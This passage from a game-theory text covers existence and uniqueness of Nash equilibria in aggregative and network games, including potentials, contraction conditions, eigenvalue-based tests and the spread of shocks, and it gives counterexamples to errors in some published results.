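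If the three firms in the example had no fixed cost, h_i(x) would be 12 − 2x, and the area under it 12x − x². Subtracting 12.25 for each open plant from that game's potential gives a potential for the game with fixed costs. It equals 23.5 when two firms produce 4 each and 23.75 when one firm produces 6 alone. The monopoly is also an equilibrium, because a second firm could earn at most 9 in revenue, less than its fixed cost of 12.25. Maximising the potential therefore finds the monopoly, while Novshek's search finds the equilibrium with two active firms.

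Each product a_i × a_j appears in the function once and applies to both players, so player j must count as much for player i as i does for j. Kukushkin showed in 2005 that this reciprocity can replace the common total. His example is a set of parking lots whose owners choose how brightly to light them. Some of the light spills over to other lots, by an amount that depends on distance and is therefore the same in both directions. Mutual friendships also qualify. For instance, if the four students in a line each act only when no neighbour does, there is an equilibrium in which only students 1 and 3 act. Equal-weight averages on such a network also work, although their weights aren't reciprocal. Each average is the sum divided by a fixed number of friends, so a best response that falls as the average rises also falls as the sum rises. The ring fails because player 1 responds to player 2, who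 doesn't respond to player 1.

Martin Jensen widened the class of aggregators in 2010. His condition requires one common function of all actions from which each player's exposure can be recovered in a suitable way. For example, if each of three players responds to the product of the other two actions, the common function is the product of all three. Kukushkin later removed Jensen's requirement that best responses have a closed graph. He also notes that an equilibrium exists under both complements and substitutes when players respond to the minimum or the maximum of the others' actions, although the common-function construction doesn't seem to cover these cases.

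Some games with a gap in the action set need a different argument. *Equilibria in a class of aggregative location games* (Harks and Klimm, 2015) studies firms that are each licensed to sell in only one market and choose both that market and a quantity. The proof fixes each firm's market, finds equilibrium quantities by Kakutani's theorem, lets one firm move to a better market, and repeats. The process ends because a list of the quantities that firms face keeps falling in dictionary order. With more than two firms, the proof requires that each firm consider its available markets equally good except for the competition in them, and without this assumption an equilibrium may not exist.

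### A faulty test for exact potentials

A potential is exact if, whenever one player changes action, it changes by the same amount as that player's payoff. A finite game has an exact potential if and only if, for any two players and any change of action by each, their gains add up to the same number whichever of them moves first. *Existence of Pure Strategy Nash Equilibria in Finite Noncooperative Games* (Luckraz, 2026) proves this, but its restatement for aggregative games is wrong because it leaves out the effect of a player's move on the total that enters her own payoff.

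A two-player game shows the error. Each player chooses 0 or 1, player 1 earns (a_1 + a_2)², and player 2 always earns 0. For a fixed total, neither payoff depends on the player's own action, so every term in the restated condition is zero and the condition holds. But when both players switch from 0 to 1, one after the other, their gains are 1 and then 0 if player 1 switches first, and 0 and then 3 if player 2 does. The sums differ, so the game has no exact potential.

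For smooth payoffs, Luckraz gives the correct condition for an exact potential: the effect of player j's action on player i's marginal payoff must equal the effect of i's action on j's. For competing firms, the effect of j's output on i's marginal payoff is P′(Q) + q_i × P″(Q). This can be the same for firms of different sizes only if P″ is zero, so the demand curve must be a straight line, a result that Cornes and Hartley credit to Monderer and Shapley. Luckraz nevertheless offers an exact potential for any demand curve, using a formula that adds up prices and omits the revenue a firm loses on the units it already sells. Another theorem in the paper has a hypothesis that every finite game satisfies, including the game between the copier and the opposer with actions 0 and 1, which has no pure equilibrium. A researcher who needs an exact potential should test both orders of moves directly.

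### Large populations

The game with a copier and an opposer still has no equilibrium when there are 50 of each. Everyone chooses 0 or 1, and N_i is the share of the other 99 people who choose 1. If 51 or more people choose 1, all copiers want 1 and all opposers want 0. If 49 or fewer do, all copiers want 0 and all opposers want 1. In both cases, exactly 50 people would choose 1 if everyone did what they wanted. But when exactly 50 people choose 1, N_i is 49/99 for those choosing 1 and 50/99 for those choosing 0, so every copier wants to switch. A copier would then gain only 1/198 by switching, compared with ½ in the two-player game.

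In a population so large that one person has no effect on the average, the problem disappears. If half the people choose 1, everyone faces an exposure of exactly ½ and is indifferent between the two actions. David Schmeidler proved in 1973 that a game with a continuum of players and finitely many actions has a pure equilibrium if payoffs depend on the player's own action and the population average. In 1984 Andreu Mas-Colell described an equilibrium as a joint distribution of payoff functions and actions, without tracking who does what. In 1992 Kali Rath gave a direct proof that applies Kakutani's theorem to the average.

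The direct proof works because indifferent people can split between two actions. Suppose that, given some average action, 20% of the population strictly prefer 1, 30% are indifferent between 0 and 1, and the rest strictly prefer 0. The indifferent people's choices can make the new average anything from 0.2 to 0.5, although nobody chooses an action between 0 and 1. The possible averages form an unbroken interval, as Kakutani's theorem requires, whatever the shape of individual payoffs.

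With a finite number n of players, a similar argument gives an approximate equilibrium, in which nobody can gain more than a small amount by switching. Suppose actions lie between 0 and 1 and exposure is the mean of the others' actions. Once the gaps in each player's best responses are filled, Kakutani's theorem gives a profile in which some players may be in a gap. If two players are, we can raise one's action and lower the other's by equal amounts until one of them reaches a true best response. This leaves the total unchanged, and repeating it leaves at most one player in a gap. Moving her to a true best response changes the total by at most 1. In all, each player's exposure changes by at most 2/(n − 1), so if a unit of exposure changes payoffs by at most L, nobody can gain more than 4L/(n − 1) by switching.

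The argument requires each person to have a small weight in everyone else's exposure, and many networks don't meet this condition however large they are. Suppose 101 people form a directed ring, and each wants to do the opposite of the one person they watch. At least one person always does the same as the person she watches, and she would gain as much by switching as she would in a ring of three.

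## How do weak interactions guarantee a single equilibrium?

The theorems of Kakutani and Tarski guarantee at least one equilibrium, but there may be several. Stefan Banach's 1922 theorem guarantees exactly one fixed point if the map is a contraction, meaning it shrinks the distance between any two points by at least a fixed factor. The best-response map T is a contraction if players respond weakly enough to one another, an assumption economists call "weak interactions".

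To use the theorem, we need to measure how far apart two action profiles are. The max distance is the largest gap in any one player's action. For example, (0.2, 0.4, 0.6) and (0.3, 0.4, 0.3) are 0.3 apart, because the third player's action differs most. Two constants then describe how strongly players interact:

- L_b is the most that any player's best response can change per unit of change in her exposure.
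- L_Φ is the most that any player's exposure can change per unit of max distance between two profiles.

Suppose each player's action set is a closed interval, possibly unbounded, and each player has exactly one best response to each exposure. If r = L_b × L_Φ is below 1, the game has exactly one equilibrium.

### The proof

If the max distance between two profiles is d, each player's exposure differs between them by at most L_Φ × d. Her best response therefore differs by at most L_b × L_Φ × d, which is r × d. This bound holds for every player, so the max distance between the two profiles of best responses is also at most r × d, and T is a contraction.

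There can't be two equilibria. T would map each one to itself, so the distance between them would stay the same, but T is a contraction and must shrink that distance.

To show that a fixed point exists, we can start from any profile and apply T repeatedly. If the first step covers a distance s, the second covers at most r × s, the third at most r² × s, and so on. The steps after the first t add up to at most r^t × s/(1 − r), which shrinks to zero as t grows, so the profiles converge. Their limit is a possible profile because the action sets are closed, and it is a fixed point because T is continuous.

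In the three-person conformity game, L_b is 0.5, the weight on the others' mean. L_Φ is 1, because a mean can't change by more than the largest change in its parts. The profile of ideal points, (0.2, 0.4, 0.6), is 0.12 away from the equilibrium of (0.32, 0.40, 0.48). The best responses to it, (0.35, 0.40, 0.45), are 0.03 away from the equilibrium, within the theorem's bound of 0.06.

Unlike the proof from Kakutani's theorem, this one doesn't require a highest or lowest action, but it does require a fixed shrinking factor. Suppose actions can be any non-negative number and each player's best response is N_i + 1/(1 + N_i), where N_i is the mean of the others' actions. Two different values of N_i always lead to best responses that are closer together than the values themselves, but when both values are large, the gap hardly shrinks. This game has no equilibrium, because every player's action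 would have to exceed the mean of the others' actions, which is impossible.

### From payoffs to the strength of responses

Modellers usually start from payoffs, so a bound on L_b that uses only payoffs is helpful. A player's marginal payoff is the derivative of her payoff with respect to her own action. If it falls by at least m per unit increase in her action and changes by at most M per unit change in her exposure, then L_b is at most M/m.

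To see why, let b be her best response to exposure N, and let b′ be a higher action that is her best response to N′. At exposure N, her marginal payoff at b can't be positive, or she would gain by moving up towards b′. It falls by at least m × (b′ − b) between b and b′, so at b′ it is at most −m × (b′ − b). At exposure N′, her marginal payoff at b′ can't be negative, or she would gain by moving back down. The change in exposure therefore raises her marginal payoff at b′ by at least m × (b′ − b). This increase can be at most M × |N′ − N|, so b′ − b is at most (M/m) × |N′ − N|. The argument also holds if either action lies at the end of the interval.

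With the conformity payoff −½(a_i − c_i)² − ½θ(a_i − N_i)², m is 1 + θ and M is θ. The ratio M/m = θ/(1 + θ) is always below 1, so people who conform to a mean have a single equilibrium however strong their taste for conformity. But with the spillover payoff c_i a_i − ½a_i² + λa_i N_i, the ratio is |λ|, which need not be below 1.

Strict concavity makes best responses single-valued but does not guarantee a unique equilibrium, because it allows m to be zero. For example, the payoff a_i N_i − ¼a_i⁴ is strictly concave in a_i, but its curvature is zero at a_i = 0. The best response is the cube root of N_i, which is infinitely steep at N_i = 0. If N_i is the mean of the others' actions, everyone choosing −1, everyone choosing 0 and everyone choosing 1 are all equilibria.

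### Averages and sums

In the linear-in-means model, a_i = α_i + ρ × N_i, where N_i is a weighted mean of the others' actions. Here L_b = |ρ| and L_Φ = 1, so the equilibrium is unique if |ρ| < 1. Tchuente gives the same condition. It doesn't depend on the number of players or the pattern of links.

At ρ = 1, a single equilibrium is no longer guaranteed. If the α_i are all zero, any profile in which everyone chooses the same action is an equilibrium, and if they are all 0.1, there is none. When ρ > 1, the outcome can depend on which actions are allowed. The rule a_i = 1 + 1.2N_i has no equilibrium if actions must be non-negative, but if any number is allowed it has exactly one, in which everyone chooses −5. The condition is therefore sufficient for uniqueness but not necessary. Another example is the game between a copier and an opposer on the interval from 0 to 1, which has r = 1 and only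 one equilibrium, (½, ½).

Some of the interactions that the theorem covers are not weak in the ordinary sense. If ρ is 0.9, a person with one friend moves nine-tenths as far as that friend does. If every α_i rises by 1, every equilibrium action rises by 10, because the direct effect of 1 is followed by further increases of 0.9, 0.81 and so on as people respond to one another.

For a sum, L_Φ is n − 1, because all the others may change their actions by the same amount in the same direction. On a network, it is the largest number of neighbours that any player has. Weak responses between pairs of players can therefore add up to a strong overall response. If each best response rises by 0.1 per unit of the others' total, r is 0.9 with ten players but 1 with eleven. With eleven, the game may have no equilibrium if actions have no upper limit.

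We can't make interactions weak by changing the units of the aggregate. Responding to the mean of two others' actions with a coefficient of 0.5 is the same as responding to their sum with a coefficient of 0.25. Switching from the mean to the sum halves L_b and doubles L_Φ, so r stays at 0.5.

The theorem is of little use for firms that share a market. When n firms without fixed costs face the price 12 − Q, each cuts output by half a unit for every unit its rivals add. L_b is therefore ½ and r is (n − 1)/2, so the theorem covers two firms but not three or more. Yet the equilibrium is unique for any number of firms. Each firm's backward reply is 12 − Q, so the total must satisfy Q = n × (12 − Q), which has one solution.

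### An error in a published version of the theorem

Tchuente states the theorem for any standard measure of distance between profiles, not just the max distance. He first shows, correctly, that each player's best response changes by at most r times the distance between two profiles. He then concludes that the whole profile of best responses also changes by at most that much. This step is valid if the distance between two profiles never exceeds the largest gap in any one action, which in practice means the max distance. It fails for the Euclidean distance, the square root of the sum of the squared gaps, because many small gaps can add up to a large distance.

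The following game satisfies the published condition and has three equilibria. Five players each choose a number from 0 to 1. Player i's best choice is −0.1 + 1.2N_i, where N_i is the mean of the other four actions, or the nearer endpoint if that number is outside the interval. The payoff −½(a_i + 0.1 − 1.2N_i)² gives this rule and is strictly concave in the player's own action.

L_b is 1.2. With Euclidean distance, L_Φ is 0.5: moving the other four actions by 1 each changes their mean by 1 and covers a distance of √4 = 2, and no other change moves the mean further for the same distance. The product is 0.6, so by the published theorem the equilibrium should be unique. But three profiles are equilibria:

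| Everyone else chooses | Target: −0.1 + 1.2N_i | Best response |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.1 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 1.1 | 1 |

The all-0 and all-1 profiles show where the proof breaks down. The Euclidean distance between them is √5 ≈ 2.24. Each player's best response differs by 1 between the two profiles, which is within the bound of 0.6 × 2.24 ≈ 1.34. But the two profiles of best responses are also 2.24 apart, so the distance has not shrunk.

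The error grows with the number of players. The Euclidean L_Φ of an equal-weight mean is 1/√(n − 1), which is 0.1 with 101 players. The published condition would then allow best responses that move almost ten units for each unit of change in the mean.

The simplest fix is to use the max distance. L_Φ is then 1 in the five-player game and the product is 1.2, so the theorem doesn't guarantee a unique equilibrium. To use another distance, we must bound the change in all the exposures together. Let Λ be the largest possible ratio of the distance between two lists of exposures to the distance between the profiles that produce them. With Euclidean distance, L_b × Λ < 1 guarantees a unique equilibrium. Λ can be as large as √n × L_Φ. In the five-player game it is at least 1, because if all five actions rise by the same amount, so do all five exposures. For a symmetric weight matrix, Λ is the largest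 absolute value among the eigenvalues.

The mistake doesn't affect Tchuente's own applications, because the theorem is correct for the max distance, which he uses for the linear-in-means model, the smooth maximum and the CES norm.

### From physics to "moderate social influence"

A similar condition appeared in statistical physics before economists used it. Physicists describe a magnet as a lattice of particles whose states are random, with probabilities that depend on the states of nearby particles. Dobrushin (1968), in *The problem of uniqueness of a gibbsian random field*, studied when these local probabilities are compatible with only one joint distribution for the whole lattice. A condition he published that year adds up the most that each other particle can shift a given particle's probabilities, and requires the total to stay below 1 by a fixed margin. If each particle has four neighbours,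 and each neighbour can shift its probabilities by at most 0.2, the total is 0.8 and the joint distribution is unique. When the condition fails, there may be several joint distributions, such as one in which most of a magnet's particles point up and another in which most point down. *A remark on Dobrushin's uniqueness theorem* (1979) gives a bound on the interaction energies that implies the condition, much as a bound on M/m implies weak interactions in a game.

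Hans Föllmer brought this way of thinking into economics in 1974. As *Local Interactions* (Özgür, 2010) recounts, Werner Hildenbrand had shown in 1971 that if people's random preferences are independent, a large economy still has prices at which average excess demand is close to zero. Föllmer let the probabilities of each person's preferences depend on other people's preferences, and asked whether these local probabilities were enough to determine the behaviour of the whole economy and its market-clearing prices.

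Horst's *Stationary Equilibria in Discounted Stochastic Games with Weakly Interacting Players* (2004) credits Glaeser and Scheinkman with introducing the condition to games in 2000, under the name "Moderate Social Influence". It requires that a player's marginal payoff depend less on the actions of all the others combined than on her own. In Horst's version, we divide the effect of each other player's action on player i's marginal payoff by the effect of i's own action, take the largest absolute value of each ratio, and add them up. The total must be at most some γ < 1 for every player. If exposure is a weighted mean, player j's effect is g_ij times the effect of exposure, and since the weights sum to one, the total is at most M/m. If exposure is a sum, the total is at most (n − 1) × M/m. These are the same bounds on r that we get from payoffs.

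Horst correctly observes that the condition excludes herding in which all players copy a leader exactly, but it still allows strong imitation. If a thousand people each respond to one leader with a coefficient of 0.9, and the leader responds to nobody, the condition holds. A change of 1 in the leader's action still moves everyone else by 0.9, so the effect of one person's change doesn't average out in a large population.

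Horst mainly studies games that players repeat over time while their actions affect a changing state, such as the level of technology. For these games, the condition has a second term for the players' influence on the future state, multiplied by β/(1 − β), where β is the weight players give to the next period's payoff relative to the current one. The multiplier is 1 if β is 0.5 and 99 if β is 0.99, so the more patient players are, the less influence on the future the condition allows them. Under this condition, the current period's game has a unique equilibrium for any fixed expectations about the future. Horst proves that the whole game has an equilibrium in which actions vary continuously with the state, but does not prove that it is the only one, so the result is weaker than for a game played once.

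Horst and Scheinkman (2006), in *Equilibria in systems of social interactions*, proved existence and uniqueness of equilibrium for infinitely many players who respond both to people near them and to the population as a whole. Özgür warns that continuity needs care when infinitely many people respond to a population average. Suppose the first k people choose 1 and everyone else chooses 0. The average is 0 for any finite k. As k grows, each person eventually switches to 1, so the average jumps to 1 in the limit. This jump does not arise if the distance between two profiles is the largest difference in any one person's action, because these profiles then never get close to the one in which everyone chooses 1.

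*A limit theorem for systems of social interactions* (Horst and Scheinkman, 2009) shows that if interactions are not too strong and the system looks the same from every location, the equilibria of games with finitely many players converge to the unique equilibrium of the game with infinitely many players. This justifies using the infinite game to approximate a large finite one.

### How shocks spread

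A contraction also limits how far a shock can move the equilibrium. Suppose the shock would move each player's best response by at most δ if her exposure stayed the same. Let D be the largest change in any player's equilibrium action. Each player's action changes by at most δ because of the shock itself and by at most r × D because of the others' reactions, so D ≤ δ + r × D, which gives D ≤ δ/(1 − r).

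If all three ideal points in the conformity game rise by 0.1, each best response rises by 0.05 at a given exposure. The bound is 0.05/0.5 = 0.1, and all three equilibrium actions rise by exactly 0.1. If only person 3's ideal point rises by 0.1, her action rises by 0.06 and the other two actions rise by 0.02 each.

On a network where people respond only to their neighbours, the effect of a shock to one person also fades with distance. Anyone else is affected only through his neighbours, so his action changes by at most r times the largest change among them. Each neighbour is at most one link closer to the shocked person, so repeating the argument link by link shows that a person h links away changes his action by at most r^h × D.

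The bound is exact in a chain where each person responds only to the next one. If r is 0.5, the effect of a shock halves at every link. In other networks, the bound can overstate the effect. On a long line where each person responds to the mean of two neighbours, also with a coefficient of 0.5, the effect falls by about 73% per link, because part of each response goes back towards the source.

Neuman and Tuschmann (2026), in *Stochastic Games on Large Sparse Graphs*, develop these ideas for networks in which each player has finitely many neighbours but the number of players may be infinite. Each player responds to the average of her neighbours' actions, and an action can be a single number or a plan that responds to random events over time. Under the central assumption that M/m is below 1, they use Banach's fixed-point theorem to prove that the equilibrium is unique. They also obtain several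 results about its local structure.

One result is that we can approximate a player's equilibrium action by solving a much smaller game. We keep only the players within h links of her and set everyone else's action to zero. If no action is larger than 1 in size, the error is at most 2r^h, where r stands for M/m. The number of links needed for a given accuracy depends heavily on r:

| r | Largest possible δ/(1 − r) for δ = 1 | Bound on a change six links away, as a share of D | Links needed for an error of at most 0.01 |
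|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 2% | 8 |
| 0.8 | 5 | 26% | 24 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 53% | 51 |
| 0.95 | 20 | 74% | 104 |

In many social networks, a few links are enough to reach almost everyone. In these networks, the approximation saves work only if r is well below 1, because at r = 0.9 the "local" game would include the whole network.

Neuman and Tuschmann also show that actions in distant parts of a network are nearly uncorrelated if the players' individual shocks are independent. After h rounds of best responses from a fixed starting point, a player's action depends only on shocks to people fewer than h links away. If two groups are far enough apart, these sets of people don't overlap, so the groups' actions after h rounds are independent. The equilibrium differs from the result of those rounds by an amount proportional to r^h. The bound on the correlation therefore shrinks with r raised to half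 the distance between the groups, rounded up (r⁵ for groups nine links apart).

If we know the equilibrium actions on the border of some part of the network, we can calculate the actions inside it exactly. Players beyond the border affect those inside only through the border actions, so once these are fixed, the players inside have a game of their own. This smaller game is again a contraction and has only one equilibrium. The inside players' actions in the full equilibrium are best responses in the smaller game, so they must be that equilibrium.

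### Yes-or-no choices with private motives

If a player adopts a product once half her friends do, her best response jumps, so no finite L_b exists. The theorem can still apply if players have private motives that others can't observe. Each player's probability of adopting then changes smoothly with the probability that her friends will adopt.

*Social Interactions in Large Networks* (Xu, 2016) uses this approach to study whether high-school students go to college. The data cover 831 American students in three schools, who named their best friends. In the model, students know one another's grades, family income and other characteristics, but not one another's private reasons for going to college. Xu proves that the equilibrium is unique if λ, a measure of peer influence, is below 1. Xu also shows that if two networks are identical within h links of a student, the student's probability of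 going to college differs between them by at most λ^(h+1). With λ at 0.5 and h at 3, that limit is about six percentage points.

Xu uses this result to estimate the model. Solving for all students' probabilities together takes a lot of computation in a large network, so he solves a small game around each student and enlarges these games as the network grows. He considers the assumption plausible for college attendance, which depends mainly on a student's own circumstances, but names fashions, financial crises and gold rushes as exceptions.

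Xu's condition is stricter than necessary for a choice between two options. Let J be the increase in the payoff from going to college when the share of friends who go rises from 0 to 1, and suppose friends who stay at home have no effect. His condition requires J to be between −2 and 2. In his model, the probability p of going to college follows a logistic curve, whose slope, p × (1 − p), never exceeds ¼. L_b is therefore at most |J|/4, and since exposure is a mean, the equilibrium is unique whenever J is between −4 and 4. Tchuente obtains the same range when exposure is a smooth maximum of friends' probabilities.

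## How strong can interactions on a network be before uniqueness fails?

The condition in the contraction theorem depends on the network only through the largest total weight that any player gives to others. It doesn't use how the links are arranged or whether best responses rise or fall with others' actions. Tests that use these features can guarantee a single equilibrium under much stronger interactions.

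### A linear game and its eigenvalues

Suppose players choose any number from 0 upwards, and each player's best response is

a_i = max(0, 1 − K × N_i),

where N_i is the sum of her neighbours' actions. The payoff a_i − ½a_i² − K a_i N_i gives this rule. Actions are substitutes if K is above 0 and complements if K is below 0. Bramoullé, Kranton and D'Amours (2014), in *Strategic Interaction and Networks*, show that several games of substitutes lead to the same rule. In one of them, neighbours provide a local public good. Each player wants one unit, and a unit from a neighbour replaces K units of her own.

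With substitutes, every best response lies between 0 and 1, so Brouwer's theorem guarantees an equilibrium. With complements, actions have no upper limit and an equilibrium may not exist.

An eigenvalue is the factor by which a network multiplies a particular pattern of changes in actions. If two linked players both raise their actions by 1, each one's exposure rises by 1, so the pattern is multiplied by 1. If one player raises her action by 1 and the other lowers his by 1, their exposures change by −1 and 1, so the pattern is multiplied by −1. The pair's eigenvalues are therefore 1 and −1.

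Suppose five players are all linked to one another. If they all raise their actions by 1, each player's exposure rises by 4, so 4 is an eigenvalue. If one player raises their action by 1, another lowers theirs by 1 and the rest don't change, each player's exposure changes by −1 times the change in their own action, so −1 is also an eigenvalue. In a star, four "leaves" are each linked only to a centre. If the leaves raise their actions by 1 and the centre lowers its action by 2, each leaf's exposure falls by 2 and the centre's rises by 4, so −2 is an eigenvalue of the star.

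Let d_i be the change in player i's action between two profiles, and e_i the change in her exposure. If links are equally strong in both directions, any set of action changes is a combination of the network matrix's eigenvectors. The sum of d_i × e_i over all players is therefore at least the smallest eigenvalue times the sum of d_i², and at most the largest eigenvalue times that sum.

### Rosen's condition

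In 1965, J. B. Rosen introduced a sufficient condition for uniqueness that he called diagonal strict concavity, which *Generalising Diagonal Strict Concavity Property for Uniqueness of Nash Equilibrium* (Altman, Hanawal and Sundaresan, 2016) restates. Each player i has a fixed positive weight r_i. For any two different action profiles, we multiply the change in each player's action by the change in her marginal payoff and by r_i, then sum over players. The condition holds if this sum is always negative.

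Two equilibria are then impossible. Suppose player i chooses more in equilibrium b than in equilibrium a. Her marginal payoff can't be positive at a, or she would raise her action, and it can't be negative at b, or she would lower it. Her marginal payoff is therefore at least as high at b as at a, so her term isn't negative. The same is true if she chooses less in b. Since no player's term is negative, the total can't be negative, which contradicts the condition.

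In the linear game, the marginal payoff is 1 − a_i − K × N_i, which changes by −(d_i + K × e_i). With equal weights, Rosen's condition requires

Σ d_i² + K × Σ d_i e_i > 0.

By the bound above, this holds for substitutes if K times the absolute value of the smallest eigenvalue is below 1, and for complements if |K| times the largest eigenvalue is below 1.

Rosen's condition can be hard to check in other games. Altman and colleagues couldn't determine whether it holds in the two-player contest for a prize, although that contest has only one equilibrium. The condition fails when one player spends nothing. If player 2 spends 0, player 1's marginal payoff is the same whether she spends 1 or 2, so the total in Rosen's condition is zero rather than negative. The condition holds, with equal weights, among profiles in which both players spend something. This is enough for uniqueness because both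 players spend something in any equilibrium.

### Equilibrium as a variational inequality

Parise and Ozdaglar (2017), in *A variational inequality framework for network games*, bring Rosen's condition and the eigenvalue conditions into one framework. Let F_i(a) be player i's marginal payoff at profile a with the sign reversed. If payoffs are concave in a player's own action, a profile a* is an equilibrium exactly when

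Σ F_i(a*) × (a_i − a_i*) ≥ 0 for every possible profile a.

This is a variational inequality. It means no player can gain by taking a small step towards any other action. With concave payoffs, this also rules out gains from larger steps.

For example, take a linked pair with K = 1.2. At the profile (1, 0), player 1's marginal payoff is 0 and player 2's is −0.2, so the sum is 0.2 × a_2. This is never negative, so (1, 0) is an equilibrium. At (0.5, 0.5), both marginal payoffs are −0.1. Moving to (0, 0) gives a sum of −0.1, so (0.5, 0.5) is not an equilibrium.

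If a game has an exact potential, the inequality is the usual first-order condition for maximising that potential. The inequality also applies to games without a potential, and mathematicians have worked out when such inequalities have exactly one solution. *Equilibrium and Pricing in Consumer Networks with Nonlinear Utilities* (2026) uses this approach to study consumers whose purchases affect one another, and proves that every list of prices leads to a single equilibrium if F is strictly monotone, which is Rosen's condition with equal weights.

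### Three tests

Parise and Ozdaglar give three tests for a unique equilibrium, each of the form

κ₁ − κ₂ × w(G) > 0.

Here κ₁, the own curvature, and κ₂, the cross effect, are the numbers m and M that bounded the slope of best responses in the last section. In the linear game, κ₁ = 1 and κ₂ = |K|. The tests differ in w(G), which measures how much the network magnifies changes:

| w(G) | Where the test applies | Property of the game |
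|---|---|---|
| Spectral norm | Any network, with complements, substitutes or a mixture | Strong monotonicity and the P_Υ condition |
| Largest row sum | The same games | The P_Υ condition |
| Minus the smallest eigenvalue | Mutual links and substitutes | Strong monotonicity if all players respond alike, otherwise the uniform P-function property |

The spectral norm, which is based on Euclidean distance, is the number Λ from the last section. If links are mutual, it equals the largest eigenvalue.

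Strong monotonicity is a slightly stronger version of Rosen's condition with equal weights. The total must be negative by at least a fixed multiple of Σ d_i². This guarantees that a unique equilibrium exists, even if actions have no upper limit.

Under the P_Υ condition, the best-response map is a contraction when each player's action is measured in a suitable unit. When actions are single numbers, the row-sum test is the same as the bound on M/m times L_Φ from the last section. It is also close to the "Moderate Social Influence" condition of 2000, although Parise and Ozdaglar describe the test as new. They extend it to actions made up of several numbers.

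The uniform P-function property is the weakest of the three. When each player's action is a single number, it requires that between any two profiles at least one player's action and marginal payoff move in opposite directions, by an amount that grows with the distance between the profiles. This is enough for uniqueness because no player's action and marginal payoff move in opposite directions between two equilibria.

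Ballester and colleagues' result fits the spectral-norm test, and Bramoullé and colleagues' result fits the smallest-eigenvalue test. *Who's Who in Networks. Wanted: The Key Player* (Ballester, Calvó-Armengol and Zenou, 2006) shows that a game in which neighbours' efforts are complements has exactly one equilibrium, with everyone active, if |K| times the largest eigenvalue is below 1. The model also lets total effort lower everyone's marginal payoff, as when more crime overall leaves less to steal. This doesn't tighten the condition, because a response to the common total only adds a square, (Σ d_i)², to the left-hand side of Rosen's inequality.

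In equilibrium, each player's action is proportional to her Bonacich centrality, which sums over all paths through the network that start from her, including those that revisit players, and weights each path by |K| raised to the number of its links. *Spectral Methods in Microeconomics* (2025) describes this sum as the effects of players' interactions rippling through the network. In the star with K = −0.3, the centre chooses about 3.44 and each leaf about 2.03. The largest eigenvalue is 2, so the spectral-norm test gives 1 − 0.6 = 0.4, which guarantees uniqueness, while the row-sum test gives 1 − 1.2 = −0.2 and is inconclusive. At K = −0.5, the sum no longer converges, and no equilibrium exists because the centre's action would have to exceed itself by 3.

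Bramoullé and colleagues use a potential to prove the smallest-eigenvalue test for the linear game with substitutes. The potential is Σ a_i − ½ Σ a_i², minus K × a_i × a_j for each linked pair. It is strictly concave exactly when K times the absolute value of the smallest eigenvalue is below 1, and its single maximum is then the game's only equilibrium.

If every player has the same number of neighbours, k, the equilibrium is unique only if the potential is concave. Everyone choosing 1/(1 + kK) is always an equilibrium in such a network. When K times the absolute value of the smallest eigenvalue exceeds 1, the potential is not concave and is highest at a profile in which somebody chooses 0, which is another equilibrium.

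### Three small networks

The tests give different answers for the following three networks:

| Network | K | Row-sum test | Spectral-norm test | Smallest-eigenvalue test | Equilibria |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five players, all linked | 0.5 | 1 − 2 = −1 | 1 − 2 = −1 | 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 | One |
| Linked pair | 1.2 | 1 − 1.2 = −0.2 | 1 − 1.2 = −0.2 | 1 − 1.2 = −0.2 | Three |
| Star with four leaves | 0.6 | 1 − 2.4 = −1.4 | 1 − 1.2 = −0.2 | 1 − 1.2 = −0.2 | One |

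When all five players are linked, everyone choosing ⅓ is an equilibrium, because 1 − 0.5 × 4/3 = ⅓. To see that it is the only one, let A be the total of all actions. An active player's action satisfies a_i = 1 − 0.5 × (A − a_i), which gives a_i = 2 − A. A player is inactive only if A is at least 2, but then nobody could be active and A would be 0. All five players are therefore active and choose the same action, which must be ⅓.

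The linked pair has an equilibrium in which both players choose 1/2.2 ≈ 0.45. But if one player chooses 1, the other's unconstrained best reply is 1 − 1.2 = −0.2, so the other chooses 0. This makes (1, 0) and (0, 1) equilibria too. The potential is 0.5 at these two profiles and about 0.45 at the equal one. The equal profile is a saddle point, since the potential falls if both players move in the same direction and rises if they move by equal amounts in opposite directions.

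The star has only one equilibrium, although it fails every test. The centre never chooses more than 1, so each leaf chooses at least 1 − 0.6 = 0.4. If the centre chooses c, the leaves together choose 4 − 2.4c, and the centre's best response is max(0, 1.44c − 1.4). For c between 0 and 1, this equals c only at c = 0, so in equilibrium the centre chooses 0 and each leaf chooses 1.

The smallest-eigenvalue test fails here because it includes changes in which the leaves move one way and the centre moves the other. Such changes would grow if every player were free to move, but in equilibrium the centre would choose less than 0 if it could, so it stays at 0 when the leaves' actions change slightly.

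Bramoullé and colleagues show that a star has a unique equilibrium for every K below 1. With four leaves, the smallest-eigenvalue test guarantees uniqueness only for K below 0.5, and an earlier condition by Ballester and colleagues only for K below 0.25. At K = 1, a second equilibrium appears, in which the centre chooses 1 and the leaves choose 0.

For four players in a line, the test identifies the exact point at which uniqueness fails, although the players don't all have the same number of neighbours. The smallest eigenvalue is about −1.618, so the test guarantees a single equilibrium for K below 0.618. At K = 0.7, there are three:

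- the ends choose 0.83 and the middle players 0.25;
- the players choose 1, 0, 0.59 and 0.59, from left to right;
- the players choose 0.59, 0.59, 0 and 1.

### Why substitutes tolerate more than complements

With complements, changes grow most easily when everyone moves in the same direction, because each player's increase encourages all her neighbours to increase too. With substitutes, changes grow most easily when neighbours move in opposite directions. In a triangle, the three players cannot all move in opposite directions from one another, so their reactions partly cancel. This also happens when five players are all linked, so the tests guarantee uniqueness for substitutes whenever K is below 1, but for complements only if |K| is below 0.25.

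The smallest-eigenvalue test can give the wrong answer for complements. With five linked players and K = −0.25, the test value is 1 − 0.25 = 0.75, which passes the test. Yet each player wants to choose 1 more than the mean of the other four, so there is no equilibrium, as with ρ = 1 in the linear-in-means model. If we replace the 1 in the best response with 0, there are infinitely many equilibria. Parise and Ozdaglar use this second game to show that the smallest eigenvalue alone does not guarantee uniqueness.

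On mutual networks with non-negative weights, the smallest eigenvalue is never larger in absolute value than the largest. The two are equal in absolute value if the players form two groups with links only between the groups, as in a pair, a star or a line. In such networks, the tests allow no stronger interactions for substitutes than for complements. Reversing the order of one group's actions turns every substitute into a complement, as with the two firms that share a market.

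Two networks with six players and nine links show how much the arrangement matters. Each player has three neighbours in both:

- In the two-sided network, the players form two groups of three, and everyone is linked to all three players in the other group. The smallest eigenvalue is −3.
- In the prism, the players form two triangles, and each player is also linked to one player in the other triangle. The smallest eigenvalue is −2.

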